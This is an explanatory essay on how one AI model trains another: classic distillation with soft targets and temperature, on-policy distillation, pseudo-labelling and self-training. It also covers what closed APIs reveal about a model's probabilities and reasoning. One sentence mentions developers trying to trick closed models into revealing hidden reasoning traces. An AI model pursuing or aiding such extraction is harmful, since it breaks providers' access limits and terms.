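# Pseudo-labelling, AI feedback and classic distillation: how one AI model trains another, and whether a model's capabilities can be kept private

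## What one model can learn from another

Developers often train one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. A company may use its own large, expensive model as the teacher to get a smaller, cheaper version of it, or it may use another company's model. There are three main methods. In classic distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible outputs. In pseudo-labelling, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. In AI feedback, the teacher judges the student's own answers.

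Which method a developer can use depends on how much of the teacher the developer can see. Many of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the company that built the model runs it on its own computers and sells access through an interface (an API). Customers send in text and get text back. Other models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Whether a company can sell the use of a closed model and keep its capabilities private depends on what passes through the API and how much a student can learn from it.

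### From a prompt to a token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Given a prompt, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

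where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one.

*Thinking*, a documentation page for Anthropic's Claude models, includes the example question "What is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462?", to which the right answer is 21. Suppose a teacher has already written "The answer is". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that its vocabulary has only four tokens, "21", "7", "3" and "147", with invented logits of 5, 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials are 148.4, 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 176.9, so the probabilities are 0.839, 0.114, 0.042 and 0.006.

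The model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. Here it would write "21" about 84 times in 100. The model adds the drawn token to the text, computes new logits for the next position, and repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. An answer of 200 tokens therefore comes from 200 full distributions, and someone who reads only the text sees none of them. Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before the draw makes it more or less random. OpenAI also lets customers add a bias of between −100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token, which at the extremes bans or forces the token, according to *Create chat completion*, a reference page for OpenAI's API.

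### Training and cross-entropy

Training changes a model's weights so that it produces better logits. In pre-training, the model works through a very large body of text, and at each position the training procedure raises the probability of the token that came next. The result is a base model, which has a broad command of language and facts but has not yet been trained for a particular use. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

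In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts. A person, a checking program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The score carries little information. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article by Thinking Machines Lab, a company that offers a training service, gives the example of a student model that gets a sum wrong. The student learns that the attempt failed, but not whether it used the wrong order of operations or made an arithmetic mistake.

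Pre-training and fine-tuning need a measure of how far the student is from its target, and so does distillation. The usual one is cross-entropy. If q is the target distribution and p is the student's, it is

H(q, p) = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose the student gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, so its most likely answer is 7, which is wrong. If the target is a hard label, meaning a single chosen answer, all the target probability is on "21" and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.30, or 1.204. If the target is the teacher's full distribution, known as a soft target, the cross-entropy is 1.194.

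These two figures are close, but they have different floors. With the hard label, the student can bring the cross-entropy down to zero by becoming certain of "21". With the soft target it cannot, because cross-entropy splits into two parts:

H(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p), where KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

H(q), which is 0.556 in the example, is the entropy of the teacher's distribution. It measures the teacher's uncertainty, so changing the student cannot reduce it. The remaining 0.638 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly. *Lecture 7* of Nathan Lambert's course on the later stages of training derives this split by adding and subtracting the teacher's log-probabilities. He concludes that minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence when the teacher is fixed. The loss on the soft target is therefore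 lowest when the student gives "7" a probability of 0.114, whereas training on the hard label keeps pushing that probability towards zero.

### What a teacher can supply

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that a supervisor can supply an answer, judge a response, or predict a distribution over the next token at some point in the student's text. A model that writes out its working before it answers can supply that working too. For the question about 1071 and 462, each kind of supervision teaches the student something different and is visible to different people.

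With the full distribution, the student learns that the answer is 21, and also that the teacher gives 7 a much higher probability than 3 and gives 147 almost none. It gets this detail at every position in the text. The teacher's owner can see the full distribution, and so can anyone who has the weights, because running the model produces the logits. Researchers call this white-box access. Anyone with it can also feed the teacher any text, including a wrong answer from the student, and read the probability the teacher gives each token.

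A paying user gets at most a small part of this. OpenAI's API can return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their log-probabilities, but only for text the model has written, and support varies by model. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support the feature. Sample code in Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* prints log-probabilities for Gemini models, but a developer has since complained, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none. In September 2025, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* listed the request for log-probabilities as "Ignored". Two of these four sources are posts by users, so it is uncertain exactly which models return log-probabilities, but together the sources point towards less access.

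All users, including paying ones, get a finished answer, such as "The greatest common divisor is 21". This is black-box access, which *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines as access to text alone, without token probabilities, hidden states or weights. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a training method for this setting, places customers of the leading closed models in it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the soft target then becomes a hard label on whichever token the teacher drew, so the training is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text.

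A developer can still recover some of the distribution by asking the same question repeatedly. The hard-label loss, averaged over many sampled answers, equals the cross-entropy against the full distribution, which is why Thinking Machines Lab describes sampled text as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. A developer who asked the four-token teacher the question a thousand times would see "21" about 839 times and "147" about six times, while white-box access gives all four probabilities at once. With a real vocabulary and a long answer, most of the alternatives would never appear in any practical number of samples.

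A student model can learn more from an answer with its reasoning trace, the working that the teacher model wrote first, than from the answer alone. In Anthropic's example, the working uses Euclid's algorithm to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, which gives 21. Training on these lines gives the student an example of a procedure that works for any pair of whole numbers, rather than only the answer for this pair.

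A model's owner can read its reasoning trace, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that anyone who runs its open-weight gpt-oss models can read the raw reasoning, while users of its hosted models cannot. Customers of closed models get a summary or nothing. The three lines of Euclid's algorithm above are such a summary, written by a separate model. Anthropic states that no setting returns the raw text, and on its newest models even the summary appears only if the customer asks for it, although the customer pays for all the hidden tokens either way. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, and Google also offers summaries derived from the raw reasoning. According to Lambert, developers at first trained on whatever a strong model's API returned. Once closed APIs stopped returning the reasoning,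 developers turned more often to open models, and some tried to trick the closed ones into revealing the hidden traces.

The teacher can also give a verdict on the student's own answer. Suppose the student has answered 7. The teacher might mark this wrong, rank it below another attempt that reached 21, or point out that 7 divides both numbers but is not the largest number that does. A paying user can get any of these by pasting the student's answer into a prompt, as can the owner or anyone who holds the weights. But a verdict covers only the answer the teacher is shown. Song and Zheng contrast it with a full distribution, which also scores the alternatives the student did not choose.

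Customers who can see a model's outputs are not necessarily allowed to train on them. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the terms of service of most commercial APIs forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models.

### Whose text the student trains on

Training is on-policy when the student learns from text it wrote itself, and off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere. Song and Zheng count even text from an earlier version of the student as off-policy, because the student has changed since.

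The distinction matters because a model builds each token on the ones it has already written. A student that trains only on the teacher's text sees only the positions that the teacher reaches, so if it makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it has no example of how to continue. In research on imitation learning, where a machine copies an expert's actions, if the student errs with a small probability ε at each of T steps, and one early error can spoil everything after it, the total error can grow in proportion to εT². If the expert instead corrects the student in the situations the student gets into, the growth can fall to εT. Under the worse bound, an answer ten times as long can have a hundred times as much error. Lambert cautions that this is more of an analogy for language models, since their training compares distributions and does not count right and wrong actions.

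Thinking Machines Lab compares off-policy distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come in positions that a beginner rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning is like playing one's own games without a coach and learning only who won. A developer with white-box access to the teacher can do better with on-policy distillation, which is like having every move of one's own game graded. The student writes an answer, and the teacher's probabilities are used to score each token in it. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the makers of the open-weight models Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use this technique and report substantial gains. The Qwen team reports that on-policy distillation took a student to 74.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition in 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning from the same starting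 point reached 67.6% in 17,920 hours. Thinking Machines Lab set out to replicate these results, and in its own runs it also found that on-policy distillation needed far less computation than reinforcement learning.

### Two meanings of "distillation"

In the narrow, technical sense, Lambert explains, "distillation" means training a student model to match a teacher's full output distribution. In everyday use it means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, and this is what people have in mind when they say that Chinese models distil from GPT or Claude. The everyday sense is imprecise. In *The distillation panic*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model to make training data for a small tool that converts PDFs to text, then trains a new model on the large body of text the tool produces. It is hard to say whether the new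 model is a distillation of GPT.

Below, "classic distillation" has the narrow sense, and "distillation" alone means any training on a teacher's outputs, whether probabilities, answers or judgements. The three methods differ as follows.

| Method | Signal from the teacher | Access needed | Whose text the student trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic distillation | A probability for every possible token at each position | White-box: the owner, or anyone with the weights | Existing text, the teacher's text or the student's own |
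| Pseudo-labelling | Finished answers, with the reasoning trace where it is visible | Black-box: any paying user | The teacher's |
| AI feedback | A rating, ranking or critique | Black-box: any paying user | Usually the student's own |

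## Classic distillation and why it needs the teacher's logits

Classic distillation grew out of attempts to make accurate models cheaper to run. The average prediction of many separately trained models (an ensemble) is usually better than the prediction of any one of them, but running ten models for every user request is slow and expensive. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil showed that one small network could learn to imitate a large ensemble, sometimes with a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters. In their method, which they called model compression, the ensemble makes predictions for a large set of examples, which need no human labels, and the small network trains to reproduce those predictions.

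In 2014, Ba and Caruana trained shallow networks, which have few layers, to imitate deep ones, and the shallow networks became as accurate as some deep networks. The same shallow networks were less accurate when trained directly on the original labelled data. They were therefore able to represent a better solution than the one they learned from ordinary labels.

Caruana and his collaborators trained the small model to minimise the squared difference between its logits and the large model's. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) showed that this was a special case of a more general method, which they named distillation. They pointed out that an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that this is still many times higher than the probability it gives to a carrot. The ratios between the probabilities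 of wrong answers carry information about how the network generalises to new images, information that the label "BMW" does not contain.

### Temperature and soft targets

A good classifier is nearly certain of most answers, so the interesting ratios sit among very small numbers. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 that has a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 it may be the other way round. This says a lot about the shapes of the two digits, but such small probabilities barely affect the cross-entropy. The remedy is to divide the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

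pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

In an invented example, a teacher model is given an untidy handwritten 2 and outputs logits of 5, 4, 1 and 0 for the four possible classes.

| Class | Logit | Hard label | Soft target, T = 1 | Soft target, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.718 | 0.411 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.264 | 0.320 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.151 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.118 |

The hard label omits that this 2 could easily pass for a 3 and that it looks more like a 7 than a 4. Imagine a student that has the teacher's logits, but with those of 7 and 4 swapped. Its loss on the hard label is 0.331, exactly the same as the teacher's, so training on that label would not correct the swap. With soft targets at T = 1, the swap adds only 0.008 to the loss, while swapping 2 and 3 instead would add 0.454, about 55 times as much. At T = 4, the two swaps add 0.008 and 0.023, so the error between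 the unlikely classes adds more than a third as much as the error between the two likeliest.

The student uses the same high temperature as the teacher during training and goes back to a temperature of 1 afterwards.

### The two-part loss

If the correct labels are available, the student can learn from them as well. Hinton and colleagues found that a weighted average of two losses worked best. With q for the teacher's distribution, p for the student's and y for the correct hard label, a common way to write it is

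L = α T² H(q at T, p at T) + (1 − α) H(y, p at 1)

where H is the cross-entropy and α sets the balance. The label term uses the student's ordinary probabilities, at a temperature of 1, and the best results generally came from giving it considerably less weight than the soft targets. A small student usually cannot match the teacher exactly, and the label term makes it err towards the correct answer.

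The factor T² keeps the balance steady when a developer changes the temperature. To see why, take the gradient of the soft-target loss C, which tells the training procedure how far to move each of the student's logits. If the student's logits are zᵢ and the teacher's are vᵢ, it is

∂C/∂zᵢ = (1/T)(pᵢ − qᵢ)

At a high temperature every zᵢ/T is small, and exp(x) is close to 1 + x for small x. With N classes this gives

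pᵢ ≈ (1 + zᵢ/T) / (N + Σⱼ zⱼ/T)

and the same for qᵢ with v in place of z. Adding a constant to every logit does not change a softmax, so both sets of logits can have a mean of zero. The sum in the denominator then vanishes, and

∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N T²)

One factor of 1/T comes from dividing the logits by T. The other arises because a higher temperature flattens the probabilities, which brings pᵢ and qᵢ closer together. Without the correction, raising the temperature from 1 to 4 would shrink the teacher's influence relative to the label's by a factor of roughly 16.

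The last line is, up to a constant, the gradient of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)², half the squared difference between the logits. Caruana's method is therefore the high-temperature limit of distillation. The approximation is already close at T = 20. For the four logits above, it gives 0.281, 0.269, 0.231 and 0.219, and the exact softmax gives 0.282, 0.268, 0.231 and 0.219.

It is less clear whether a developer should go to that limit. Matching logits trains the student to reproduce even very negative ones, which the teacher's own training hardly constrained and which may be mostly noise, though they may also contain something useful. Hinton and colleagues found that the answer depended on the size of the student. With 300 or more units in each of its two layers, any temperature above 8 worked about equally well. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly better, which suggests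 that ignoring the most negative logits helps a very small student.

### What Hinton and colleagues found

Their first tests used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The teacher had two layers of 1,200 units and trained on 60,000 images, with random shifts of up to two pixels and other measures against overfitting (memorising the training examples). It made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, with 800 units per layer and none of these measures, made 146 errors. When the smaller network was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. It had seen no shifted images, so it must have learned what the teacher knew about them from the teacher's probabilities.

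In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still made only 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of these errors occurred because the student's bias for the class 3, a constant that it adds to that logit, was much too low. After they raised the bias by 3.5, the student made 109 errors and recognised 98.6% of the threes. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. The 98.6% is somewhat inflated, because they chose the correction that gave the best results on the test set, and a developer with no threes could not have done so. But even without the correction, the student recognised 87% of the threes.

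The baseline in the speech experiment was a slightly outdated version of the model behind Android's voice search, with 85 million parameters and trained on about 2,000 hours of speech. It assigns short slices of sound, called frames, to 14,000 classes, and it classified 58.9% of test frames correctly. An ensemble of ten such models reached 61.1%. A single model distilled from the ensemble reached 60.8%, keeping most of the gain at a tenth of the size. Both the ensemble and the distilled model reduced the share of words the system got wrong from 10.9% to 10.7%.

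Soft targets made a much larger difference when data was scarce. With 3% of the speech data and hard labels, the baseline model's accuracy peaked at 44.5% before it overfitted. With soft targets on the same 3%, accuracy settled at 57.0%. Those targets came from a model trained on all the data, so the student learned indirectly from the other 97%, which is why the method appeals to anyone with access to a good teacher.

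Hinton and colleagues also trained 61 specialist networks, each for a group of easily confused classes, on an internal Google collection of 100 million images. Adding the specialists to a general network raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%. The team had not yet shown that it could distil the specialists back into one network. Developers of language models worked on much the same problem about ten years later.

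### Word-level distillation

A language model is a classifier too, with the next token as the class. On that basis Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied Hinton's loss to machine translation. For a source sentence s and a reference translation with words t₁ to t_J, the word-level loss is

L = −Σⱼ Σₖ q(k | s, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁) log p(k | s, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

The inner sum is the cross-entropy with the teacher's soft target at one position, taken over every word k in the vocabulary. The outer sum adds these cross-entropies over all positions. At each position, the teacher and student have read the same reference text up to that point, and the student learns to predict the next word as the teacher does. If the human translator wrote "big" where "large" would have done equally well, ordinary training lowers the probability of every other word, including "large", while training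 on the teacher's distribution can keep the probability of "large" high.

Kim and Rush tested this on four million English–German sentence pairs with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The teacher had four layers of 1,000 units, and the students had two layers of 300 or 500. Weighting the teacher's distribution and the reference words equally worked better than giving the teacher 90% of the weight. A temperature of 1 worked best of those they tried, perhaps because a distribution over next words is often already spread across several reasonable choices. Word-level distillation beat training without a teacher, but training on whole translations by the teacher did better still on English–German.

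Since the student practises only on the reference text, word-level distillation has the usual weakness of off-policy training.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation avoids this by moving the teacher's probabilities onto the student's own text. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab describes, the teacher computes the probability that it would itself have given to each token of the student's answer. Because the text already exists, the teacher can do this for all positions in a single pass, without the slow work of writing token by token. Each token xₜ gets the score

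Aₜ = log q(xₜ) − log p(xₜ)

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and on everything the student has written so far. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. A developer who already has a program for reinforcement learning can keep nearly all of it and replace the reward with this score.

Take the question about the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, where the teacher gave "21" a probability of 0.839 and "7" a probability of 0.114, while the student gave them 0.30 and 0.40. If the student writes "21", the score is ln(0.839/0.30), or +1.03. If it writes "7", the score is ln(0.114/0.40), or −1.26. The average penalty over the student's own draws, across all four tokens, is 0.80. This average is the reverse KL divergence:

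KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Reverse KL puts the student's distribution first, whereas the KL divergence in Hinton's loss, called forward KL, puts the teacher's first. The order matters when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives two good continuations a probability of one half each, and the student always picks the same one. The reverse KL is only ln 2, or about 0.69, but the forward KL is infinite, because the student gives zero probability to a continuation that the teacher picks half the time. Reverse KL heavily penalises a student for writing things that the teacher almost never would. Researchers call it mode-seeking because the student tends to settle on one of the teacher's likely behaviours.

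*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* finds that reverse KL makes the student's output less varied and gives an unstable signal where the teacher is uncertain. The paper proposes adding forward KL at those positions. On six mathematics benchmarks, this raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right by 1.4 percentage points for the smallest student and 5.1 for the largest.

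The scores also measure how likely the teacher finds each token given the preceding text, rather than whether the answer is correct. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a student that gets a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan wrong because it treats the question as arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalise the tokens that begin the misguided stretches of reasoning, but the wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it is entirely predictable from that reasoning. The teacher's judgement at each step limits the quality of the signal.

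The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of further training for the largest models. The smaller models skip most of this and learn from the larger models' logits, which takes about a tenth of the processor time. The Qwen team also compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, using an 8-billion-parameter student. Distillation scored about 7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 10 points higher on AIME 2025. It also raised the share of AIME 2024 problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged.

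Thinking Machines Lab began with a student that had trained on 400,000 prompts with answers from another model and scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, covering some 77,000 prompts, raised its score to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% by only adding more written answers would have taken about two million prompts in total. On that estimate, on-policy distillation needs a ninth of the computation if the answers already exist and about a thirtieth if the teacher has to write them. These ratios are rough because the two million figure is extrapolated from a trend line.

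In another experiment, the company trained a base model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up with the teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning had taken and, by the company's estimate, with 50 to 100 times less computation. The company's explanation is that most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for strategies that work, and a student with a teacher can skip the search.

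### Many teachers, and teachers of a different origin

By 2026, developers were also using on-policy distillation to combine models. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a shift that year towards training many specialists and merging them back into one model. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models whose developers did the merging by distillation.

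Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *MOPD* how Xiaomi, the maker of MiMo, does this. The developers fine-tune one model on a broad set of examples, then use reinforcement learning to train copies of it as separate specialists, for instance in mathematics, following instructions and software engineering. The student starts from the same fine-tuned model. It writes answers to prompts from all the domains, and the specialist for each prompt's domain scores the answer's tokens. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) adds to the token score a weighted reward for the outcome of the whole answer.

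Ma and colleagues compared this with other ways to combine skills, using a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. On a scale where 0 is the starting student's level and 1 is the specialists' level, the distilled model averaged 0.937. Reinforcement learning on all domains at once reached 0.882, fine-tuning on the specialists' written answers reached 0.824, and a plain average of the specialists' weights scored 0.328. On MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, the student matched or slightly exceeded its teachers on five of seven benchmarks.

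All of these teachers were closely related to the student. Ma and colleagues then replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at mathematics, and changed nothing else. The student had scored 54.5% on the 2026 AIME problems before any distillation and 65.3% after learning from its own specialist, but it scored only 51.6% after learning from the stronger teacher. With a variant of the loss that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the score fell below 1%. At the start of training, the gap between student and teacher, measured by reverse KL, was about five times as large with the outside teacher as with the student's own specialist. The student kept writing text to which the outside teacher assigned low probability, so nearly all the scores were penalties.

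This run used only one pair of models, with settings chosen for a different teacher, and better settings might have worked. But *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports a related difficulty even among teachers derived from the same model. A 4-billion-parameter student recovered the skills of a finance teacher trained with reinforcement learning, but struggled to learn from medicine and tool-use teachers fine-tuned on written examples. Starting the student from a merged copy of the teachers' weights helped, but an outsider could do that only if those weights were public.

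Whether a larger teacher calls for on-policy training depends on what the developer wants to preserve. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on agent tasks, using teachers with 8 billion. Fine-tuning on the teachers' text recovered 99.3% of their skill on these tasks, off-policy training with soft targets recovered 93.0%, and on-policy distillation recovered 73.3%. Outside those tasks the ranking was reversed, with losses of 14.8, 11.7 and 3.3 points respectively. White-box access therefore does not guarantee a better student on the target tasks, but here it reduced how much the student lost on others.

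### How much of the distribution a developer needs

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per number, a full distribution takes up 300 kilobytes per position. A million tokens of text would therefore need 300 gigabytes, compared with a few megabytes for the text itself. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model with 250 billion parameters and twelve specialist teachers, calls this kind of signal "trivial to write down and expensive to serve".

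Most developers therefore look for something smaller. One option is to keep only the k most likely tokens at each position. Ma and colleagues used k = 64, which is small enough to send like an ordinary reward. Each token on the list adds p log(p/q) to the loss, where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. This term is lowest when p is q/e, about 37% of q, so the student could reduce its loss by moving probability to tokens that are not on the list. Adding q − p to each term moves the minimum to p = q. With this correction and specialists of the same origin, the student reached 0.909, slightly below the 0.937 it reached with scores for single tokens.

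The direction of the KL divergence determines which tokens belong on the list. Forward KL uses the teacher's most likely tokens and reverse KL uses the student's, according to *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that publishes tools for training open models. With reverse KL, the teacher has to supply probabilities for tokens that may rank low in its own predictions.

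The single-token score needs the least from the teacher, only one number per position. In on-policy distillation, that number is the teacher's probability for a token that the student chose. OpenAI's API can return log-probabilities only for text that OpenAI's own model has written. Where the provider still supplies them, a customer could use them for a rough form of word-level distillation on the teacher's answers, but not to grade the student's own attempts.

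### The tokenizer problem

Even complete logits are of limited use if the teacher and student have different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Each family of models tends to have its own. One tokenizer might split "1071" into "107" and "1", and another into "10" and "71". The loss compares the two models' probabilities for the same token i at the same position, but a student with no token for "107" has no probability to compare with the teacher's, and the positions do not line up either.

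A developer can partly get around this by comparing longer stretches of text. The probability of a stretch is roughly the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the student gives "10" a probability of 0.5 and then "71" a probability of 0.4, it gives "1071" a probability of about 0.20. If the teacher gives "107" a probability of 0.6 and then "1" a probability of 0.5, it gives "1071" about 0.30. The score for the whole number is ln(0.30/0.20), or +0.41. This works for text the student has already written, but it gives only one score for the student's two tokens and none for the tokens it could have chosen instead.

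To recover the alternatives, the developer needs a mapping between the vocabularies. The simplest kind pairs tokens that stand for the same characters, such as common words and punctuation marks, and drops or redistributes the probability of the rest. This loses more information when the vocabularies overlap less, and the loss is probably worst for numbers, computer code and languages that one of the tokenizers splits into many small pieces. The Qwen team and Thinking Machines Lab did not need a mapping to get the large savings they report, because they used Qwen teachers for Qwen students. The MiMo developers did not need one either, because their specialists began as copies of the student's own starting model.

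### A method for owners and for open-weight teachers

A company that distils its own model has everything it needs for classic distillation. It can read every logit, feed the teacher any text, choose a student with the same tokenizer, and train teacher and student from the same starting point. It can also use an old version of a model to restore abilities that a new version has lost. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a Qwen model on internal company documents, and the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original model brought the score back up to 83%, and the student kept what it had learned from the documents.

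An outsider can do much the same with an open-weight teacher. Thinking Machines Lab points out that any open-weight model that follows instructions can be the teacher, as long as there is a way to compute its log-probabilities for a given text. The outsider may not need the hardware to run the teacher, because a hosting service can do the computing. The tokenizer and the teacher's training history may still cause problems, but the outsider can look for a student that suits the teacher, or first fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers to bring the two closer.

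The owner of a closed teacher decides whether classic distillation is possible. If the API returns only text, a rival can still ask the teacher as many questions as it can pay for, but it can't find out what probability the teacher would give the next token of the student's own answer.

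## Pseudo-labelling: training on a model's answers

A rival who cannot see a closed teacher's probabilities can still collect its answers and train on them as if they were correct. Researchers call such answers pseudo-labels. The first users of pseudo-labelling wanted to learn from a few human-labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, not to copy someone else's model.

In the classic procedure, called self-training, a developer trains a model on the labelled examples and runs it on the unlabelled ones. The developer then trains on the model's most confident predictions together with the original labels. The resulting model can label the data again for another round. Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, cite versions of this from as early as 1995. They also propose a broader definition of pseudo-labels that includes classic distillation,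 since a soft target is also a label that a model assigns.

### Labels from the model itself

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, brought the idea to deep neural networks, in a version with no confidence test at all. The network takes its own most likely class for every unlabelled image as the true one, however unsure it is, and works these labels out afresh each time its weights change. The loss is

L = L(labelled) + α L(pseudo-labelled)

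where both terms compare the network's predictions with hard labels. At first the network's guesses are poor, so α stays at zero for the first 100 rounds of training, then rises steadily to 3 by round 600. Lee warns that if α is too high it disturbs the learning from real labels, and if it is too low the unlabelled images contribute nothing.

Lee tested this on the MNIST digits by hiding most of the labels.

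| Labelled images | Error with labels only | Error with pseudo-labels added |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.89% | 16.15% |
| 600 | 8.57% | 5.03% |
| 1,000 | 6.59% | 4.30% |
| 3,000 | 3.72% | 2.80% |

Lee explains that a network can learn from its own guesses because training on the top class pushes every prediction towards certainty. With 600 labels, the average entropy of the predictions on unlabelled images fell from 0.035 to 0.007. If the images of each class form a dense cluster, with few images in between, the network can be certain about nearly all of them only if the boundary between two classes runs through the sparse region, which is usually where it belongs. According to Kage and colleagues, this is also why most later methods use hard pseudo-labels. Without such clusters, where two classes blend into each other, the same training makes the network more certain but not more accurate.

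Six years later, Xie, Luong and colleagues at Google used a separate teacher and far more data in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019). They started with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and about 300 million other images whose labels they ignored. They dropped any of the 300 million on which a small classifier had a confidence of 0.3 or less. For each class they took up to 130,000 of the images classified with the highest confidence, and duplicated images in classes that had fewer. This left 130 million images, 81 million of them distinct.

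A teacher trained on ImageNet labelled these images, and a larger student trained on both sets together. The student then became the teacher for a new student. Accuracy reached 87.6% after one round, 88.1% after two and 88.4% after three, while the same large network trained on ImageNet alone reached 85.5%. The previous best system reached 86.4% using 3.5 billion tagged Instagram photographs.

These runs used soft labels, so the method overlaps with classic distillation. Xie and colleagues found that hard labels worked about as well for images the teacher was confident about, but could lower the student's accuracy when used for images the teacher was unsure about.

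### How a student can overtake its teacher

Part of the gain came from the student's size, but a student no bigger than its teacher also outscored it. A network with 30 million parameters scored 84.0% after training on ImageNet alone, and a student of the same design scored 85.1% after learning from that network.

One reason is that the student saw about a hundred times as many images. The teacher's labels contain errors, but they also show the student how the teacher classifies a much wider range of photographs. When Xie and colleagues used only 1.3 million unlabelled images, this network's gain shrank from 1.1 points to 0.6, though they also used milder distortions in that run.

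The distortions are the "noise" in the method's name. A student with the same design as its teacher can match the teacher's soft labels for the same pictures perfectly by becoming a copy of it, and then has nothing left to learn. Xie and colleagues therefore gave the teacher clean images and the student altered ones, for instance shifted or with changed brightness, and switched off random parts of the student's network during training. If the teacher recognises a dragonfly in a clear photograph, the student has to give the same answer for a darkened copy, which the teacher itself might have got wrong. Without noise on the unlabelled images, the student reached only 84.3%.

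Filtering also helps, because it makes the training labels more accurate than the teacher is on average. Suppose a teacher labels 10,000 items and gets 90% of them right, which leaves 1,000 wrong labels. If it is right on 97% of the 6,000 items it is most confident about, a developer who keeps only those has 180 wrong labels, and the error rate falls from 10% to 3%.

But the developer also throws away the 3,180 correct labels among the other 4,000 items. These are probably the harder items, from which a student could have learned the most.

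Real labels remained important in the Google experiments. When Xie and colleagues trained their smallest network on pseudo-labelled images alone, its accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when they used ImageNet's own labels. Training on both at once raised it to 77.9%.

### How errors reinforce themselves

A few random labelling errors do little harm. If a teacher mislabels one in ten pictures of a 7 at random, most of the 7s in the student's training data still have the right label, and the student learns the right rule. But if the teacher labels every 7 with a crossbar as a 4, the student learns that rule too, and more data from the same teacher won't correct it.

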